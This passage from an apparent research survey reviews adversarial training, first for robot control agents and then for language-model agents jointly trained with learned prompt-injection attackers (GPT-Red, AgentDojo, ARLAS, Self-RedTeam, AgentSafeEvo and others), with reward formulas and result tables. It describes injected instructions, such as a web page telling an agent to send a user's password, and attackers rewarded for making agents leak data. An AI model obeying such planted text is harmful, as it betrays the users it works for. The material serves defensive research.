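Other choices favor the agents. Andam and colleagues used the attackers to pick the best agent from each search and then reported that agent's score under the same attackers, so the table does not show what a typical training run produces. They also chose the tolerance separately for each robot. With a tolerance of 10% instead of 20%, RaC-Radial's return on HalfCheetah under robust Sarsa fell from 4680 to 888. The reported averages are interquartile means, which leave out the worst quarter of episodes, so an attack that topples a robot in one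 episode out of five could leave them almost unchanged. The study used only one budget for each robot, so it does not show how quickly robustness declines at larger budgets.

### Does smoothness need help?

The Walker2d result seems at first to confirm Liang and colleagues' objection. Under attack, the agent scored 401 with smoothness alone, 185 with worst-case values alone, and 4444 with both. Andam and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. They prove a bound on the loss that contains both WocaR-RL's objective and a smoothness term, so the smoothness term can still grow if training improves only the objective. WocaR-RL's policy objective rewards good actions in the true state, but it doesn't directly make the network react less to a false reading.

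Much of the plain smoothness agents' collapse on Walker2d may, however, come from a penalty that was too weak rather than from a plan that smoothness cannot repair. The search for those agents tried penalty weights only up to 0.1, whereas Zhang and colleagues had tried weights up to 1 in 2020. RaC-SA, which uses smoothness with a different weighting and no worst-case values, kept a return of 3866 on Walker2d and had the best attacked return of any method on HalfCheetah.

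The Hopper results are harder to explain this way. RaC-SA did slightly worse there than plain smoothness, and adding worst-case values to smoothness gained only 22 points. The best method, RaC-Radial, still lost over 40% of its clean return. A fragile plan is a plausible cause, since a one-legged robot has little margin for error, but no experiment in the study separates the effect of the agent's plan from that of its sensitivity. An experiment could do this by adding the same small errors to each agent's actions and comparing how much return each one loses. Any difference would then come from the agents' plans, because the errors would no longer depend on how their networks respond to sensor readings.

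The study includes no jointly trained agents, but its results can be compared indirectly with those of the same group's other 2026 study. That study tested its retrained ATLA agents in a test of the same size, and its figures for smoothness alone match those in the table. Several methods with no adversary scored thousands of points higher than those ATLA agents under attack on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On this evidence, plain ATLA with the same number of agent steps is a poor choice.

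That comparison is not enough to judge joint training in general, because the retrained ATLA lacked the LSTM and the smoothness penalty used in its best 2021 results. A fair comparison would give both methods memory, the smoothness penalty and equal computation, then attack both with new adversaries that also have memory.

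## Joint training of attackers and language-model agents

A language-model agent has memory by default, because it rereads the history of its task before each action. It acts by calling tools, such as functions that search the web or open an inbox, and its observations are the text they return. Strangers write much of this text. If a web page contains an instruction to send the user's password somewhere, the agent may obey. Researchers call this attack *indirect prompt injection*. In joint training, a second language model writes such instructions, or whole hostile tasks, and earns a reward when the agent goes wrong.

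### What replaces the perturbation set

Robotics studies usually limit how far the attacker can move an observation from its true value. This limit works poorly for text, because inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while adding a paragraph of advertising may not change what the agent does. Studies of language-model agents instead limit where the attacker may write and require the resulting text to look plausible.

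*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against its own models. The attacker may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the files that hold the user's standing instructions. Programs and other language models check each attack, sometimes for length or format, and invalid attacks receive no reward. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests, had already suggested such limits as a way to model realistic attackers.

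*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) enforces plausibility with a *world model*, a network that predicts the next web page. If the attacker requests a notice, for example, the world model adds it in the style of the current page. It softens or drops implausible requests, such as removing the whole site. The attacker therefore resembles PA-AD's director, and the world model acts as a generator that can't always produce what the director specifies.

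An injection usually adds text and leaves the rest of the page in place. An ideal agent could ignore the planted instruction and still finish the task, so robustness need not make the agent less useful. This is close to the restriction that Li and colleagues proposed for control tasks, where no false observation may change the best action. This no longer holds when the attacker supplies false facts, because an agent that reads a wrong price may have no way to detect the error. Hashmi and colleagues also don't verify that a task remains feasible after an injection, and their world model sometimes removes a control that the task needs.

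Feasibility matters for the reward too, because an attacker rewarded for every failure can be rewarded for making the task impossible or for mistakes the agent would have made anyway. Hashmi and colleagues reward the attacker only for a "success flip". They take a run in which the agent succeeded, replay it up to a chosen step, insert the injection, and reward the attacker if the agent now fails. ARLAS, the method Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, uses a different rule. The attacker gains 1 if the agent leaks private data, but both players lose 1 if the agent fails its task without leaking data. Because both players can lose at once, the game is not zero-sum, although the paper calls it that.

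### How sampled attacks lose their variety

A language model samples its text from a probability distribution, so a language-model attacker is stochastic even without an entropy bonus. Reinforcement learning can still make it nearly deterministic. If two tactics succeed 60% and 50% of the time, an attacker rewarded only for success does best by always using the first. Many studies add a penalty for the KL divergence from the starting model, which works like the prior in the soft constrained adversary. If the starting model used both tactics equally and the penalty has a weight of 0.05, the best attacker uses the first tactic 88% of the time.

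Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, observed this narrowing in chat models without tools. Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains one model in both roles, so that it disguises a harmful request and then tries to answer the disguised request safely. They also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, and used another language model to sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker with the fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, although it started from varied requests. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. The effective number of tactics, which is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same diversity, was 4.6 with self-play and 1.9 with the fixed defender.

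Other measures of variety compare the attacks directly. Liu and colleagues also counted shared word sequences and compared *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a network assigns to sentences so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Both methods can rate attacks as varied when they use the same tactic on different topics. Wallace and colleagues instead replayed attacks that had worked on one model against eight others. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had found weaknesses specific to each model.

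ARLAS measures the average distance between the embeddings of all attacks from all versions of the attacker so far. This average can rise even if every version has collapsed. If each version repeats a single attack, and the attacks of different versions are at distance 1 from each other, the average is 0 after one version, 0.5 after two and 0.67 after three. ARLAS trains the agent against attackers from the whole pool, so the average describes the variety of attacks the agent faces, but it doesn't show that any one attacker stays varied.

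The remedies resemble those for robots, although none of these studies relies on an entropy bonus:

- **A changing defender.** In self-play, a tactic stops paying once the defender learns to resist it.
- **Several defenders.** With one defender, Wallace and colleagues found that attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Including many defenders with different strengths made the attacker look for the weakness of each.
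- **Past opponents.** ARLAS draws the attacker for each episode from all earlier versions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, keep past versions of both players.
- **Varied starting material.** CoER's attacker first imitates successful attacks by two larger models.

Automated attacks need to be effective as well as varied. When OpenAI introduced *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it noted that automated attackers tended either to repeat known tactics or to produce new ones that did not work.

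### AgentSafeEvo, step by step

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, let the attacker write the whole task. The attacker and the defender, their name for the agent, both start from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. An untrained attacker can't reliably write valid tasks, so it first imitates about 10,000 hostile and 10,000 ordinary examples. The hostile ones cover six types of attack, including injections, misleading tool descriptions and false information. Joint training then repeats these steps:

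1. The program draws a *seed*, which consists of a scenario, an intent and a set of tools. Half of the 12,000 seeds are harmless.
2. The attacker writes five tasks from the seed. Each contains a user's request, tool descriptions and the replies that the tools will give.
3. The defender attempts each task eight times, which makes 40 attempts per seed.
4. A larger model judges each attempt. The defender gets +1 for behaving safely and −1 otherwise, and another +1 or −1 depending on whether it completed the legitimate part of the task. If the whole request is harmful, a safe refusal counts as completion.
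5. The attacker's reward for a task is the defender's average reward over the eight attempts, with the sign reversed.
6. Both models update with GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the critic's estimate with the average of a group.

The defender's group is its eight attempts at one task, and the attacker's group is the five tasks from one seed. If $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the defender's rewards on task $i$, the advantages are

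$$A_D^{(i,j)}=\frac{R_D^{(i,j)}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad A_A^{(i)}=\frac{-\mu_i-m}{s}$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the attacker's five rewards. When all rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero. The defender therefore learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails.

AgentSafeEvo multiplies both players' advantages by a weight that is larger for tasks on which the defender's results vary:

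$$w_i=1+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_k|\sigma_k-\bar\sigma|},\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average of the five standard deviations. The table gives a worked example for an invented group of five tasks. "Pass" means safe and complete, which earns a reward of 2, and "fail" means unsafe and incomplete, which earns −2.

| Defender's eight attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Attacker's advantage | Weight | Weighted advantage |
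|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pass | 2 | 0 | −1.36 | 0.70 | −0.95 |
| 6 pass, 2 fail | 1 | 1.73 | −0.60 | 1.39 | −0.84 |
| 4 pass, 4 fail | 0 | 2 | 0.15 | 1.50 | 0.23 |
| 8 safe but incomplete | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 8 fail | −2 | 0 | 1.66 | 0.70 | 1.16 |

The defender learns only from the second and third tasks. The weighting raises their influence, but the task that the defender always fails still reinforces the attacker most strongly. Because the weight ranges only from 0.5 to 1.5, it reduces the attacker's preference for such tasks without removing it. AdvSim2Real has a stricter rule for its task writer, which is separate from its attacker. The task writer's reward peaks when the agent solves a task half the time and falls to zero when the agent always or never solves it.

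AgentSafeEvo does little to keep its attacker varied. The published settings list no entropy bonus and set the KL penalty's weight to zero, so variety has to come from the seeds and the changing defender. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward. If the attacker earns 1.00 for each of four tasks and 1.25 for the fifth, because the judge scored a single attempt differently, the fifth gets an advantage of 2. Wang, Wen and colleagues don't measure how varied the resulting attacks are.

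### What AgentSafeEvo gained

The next table separates the effects of training against a frozen attacker, letting the attacker learn, and weighting the tasks. Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 test cases, and AgentHarm measures how far an agent carries out harmful requests. ALFWorld tests planning in a household described in text, and ToolHop consists of questions that require several tools to answer. All figures are percentages except the AgentHarm score.

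| Training | Agent-SafetyBench: attack success | AgentHarm: harm score | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | ALFWorld | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 50.4 | 22.2 | 53.6 | 30.3 | 21.8 |
| Frozen attacker | 31.0 | 30.0 | 6.7 | 61.4 | 30.9 | 39.4 |
| Learning attacker, no weights | 22.9 | – | – | – | 36.7 | 40.1 |
| AgentSafeEvo | 17.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 66.5 | 43.7 | 48.0 |

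Of the 31 points gained on Agent-SafetyBench, 18 came from the frozen attacker, 8 from letting the attacker learn, and 5 from the weights. On AgentDojo, the frozen attacker alone produced nearly all of the reduction in attack success. The agent also became more useful on ALFWorld and ToolHop, while its accuracy on a function-calling benchmark stayed at about 66%.

Wang, Wen and colleagues still found a conflict between safety and usefulness when they weighted only the attacker's updates. Attack success on Agent-SafetyBench fell further, to 14.1%, but accuracy on ALFWorld dropped to 29.1%. They suggest that shared weights coordinate the two learners, though the experiment does not test that explanation.

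The attacker improved as well. On 100 held-out seeds, the final attacker succeeded against the original defender 92.6% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the attacker before joint training. It succeeded against the final defender 49.8% of the time, so the low scores on public benchmarks are a poor guide to the defender's worst case. Its attacks also worked better on models it had not trained against, with the success rate against GPT-5 rising from 12.3% to 22.5%.

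### Other jointly trained agents

These results come from three other methods. For ARLAS, attack success is the share of episodes in which its own final attacker made the agent leak data. CoER's figures come from one attacker that adapts its text during each task but has the same weights against every defender. Self-RedTeam's figures come from a fixed set of disguised harmful requests.

| Method and model | Attack success, before and after | Usefulness, before and after |
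|---|---|---|
| ARLAS, Gemma3 12B | 55% / 37% | Web tasks without attack: 38% / 56% |
| ARLAS, Qwen3 14B | 12% / 17% | AgentDojo tasks: 30% / 31% |
| CoER, joint training only | 41% / 26% | Tool tasks without attack: 78% / 79% |
| CoER, complete method | 41% / 0.2% | Tool tasks without attack: 78% / 80% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | 74% / 37% | Harmless requests answered: 99% / 97% |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama3.1-8B | 68% / 21% | Harmless requests answered: 98% / 94% |

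ARLAS worked on the Gemma model but not clearly on the Qwen model, which leaked little before training and slightly more often to the final attacker afterward. On AgentDojo, which neither model had trained on, attack success fell only slightly, from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen.

Gemma's gain in usefulness is also more fairly judged against an agent trained on the same tasks with no attacker. That agent completed 59% of the tasks, against 56% for ARLAS, so joint training lowered the completion rate by about 3 points. This loss does not show in a comparison with the untrained model, and the same may be true in other studies that start from small models with much to learn about the tasks themselves.

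CoER's near-zero attack success rate owes more to imitation than to joint training. After training the attacker and defender together, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues ran the resulting attackers against two larger models. They kept 5,760 runs in which the larger models stayed safe and finished the task, and trained the defender to copy them. Attack success fell from 26% to 0.2%, and the share of tasks completed safely under attack rose from 55% to 76%. Joint training still contributed, because with equal numbers of examples and updates, the defender did best when it had trained jointly beforehand and the examples came from the attackers that had evolved in joint training.

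Self-RedTeam reduced conversation quality more. Training Qwen2.5-14B by self-play alone cut its win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 37% to 21%. Liu and colleagues restored it to 38% by mixing in ordinary conversations, but 37% of attacks then succeeded, compared with 27% under self-play alone.

They also prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, according to the reward model. The defender can always get a reward of zero by refusing, so if some prompt gave it less than zero, the attacker would switch to that prompt. But a model that refuses everything also meets this guarantee, and training may not reach an equilibrium.

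AdvSim2Real shows how hard it can be to tell how much of an agent's improvement comes from training against an attacker. Its agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, trained first on web tasks whose difficulty was adjusted and then against an attacker. Under attack, it completed 48.1% of tasks at the start, about 54% after the first stage and 57.5% at the end, so about two thirds of the improvement came in the first stage. Yet when Hashmi and colleagues skipped that stage, the final result under attack was only 0.4 points lower. The two kinds of training seem to provide much of the same benefit. Without attacks, completion rose from 74.9% to 81.3%, and skipping the first stage lowered the final rate by 4.7 points.

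### Which findings from control tasks carry over

Experiments have found that an attacker that learns is a better training partner than a fixed one. Besides AgentSafeEvo's comparison, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B gave in to 50% of disguised requests after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play, with ordinary conversations included in both kinds of training. Training against past versions of an opponent also helps, though less. An agent trained only against the latest attacker leaked data in 41% of episodes against ARLAS's final attacker, compared with 34% for an agent trained against all earlier versions. In CoER, training with past versions of both players lowered attack success from 28% to 26%.

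Limited evidence suggests that the attacker and defender do not simply go round in circles. If they did, as in the swap game, a late attacker would do badly against some earlier defenders. Wallace and colleagues found that later attackers were better against nearly all versions of the defender. AgentSafeEvo and ARLAS with Gemma show the same pattern, and in both, later defenders also resisted earlier attackers at least as well as earlier defenders did. But these runs were short, with ARLAS training for 15 rounds and AgentSafeEvo for 120 steps.

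Language-model agents have been tested against new attackers less thoroughly than robots have in the best robot tests. Neither Wang, Wen and colleagues nor Wang, Li and colleagues report training a new attacker against their finished agents. Liu and colleagues used three outside attack methods, one of which plans over several turns of conversation and still succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 66% of the time, down from 76%. When Hashmi and colleagues used Kimi-K3, a much stronger model, as the attacker, their agent completed 30.7% of tasks, up from 23.0%.

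OpenAI trained GPT-Red against earlier models and then added its attacks to the training of the production model, GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 did not train together. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also finds attacks before training the defender on them. In one test, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. This tests whether the defence extends to harder attacks, but only those from the same attacker.

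A deterministic adversary is enough against a fixed agent. Showing this needs no new experiment, because there are only finitely many attacks of limited length. It is still an assumption that randomness helps the agent learn. Liu and colleagues show that self-play keeps attacks varied and, separately, that it produces safer models, but they do not show that the variety made the models safer. As with robots, a direct test would compare equally strong attackers that differ in randomness, which researchers could adjust here by changing the weight of the KL penalty.
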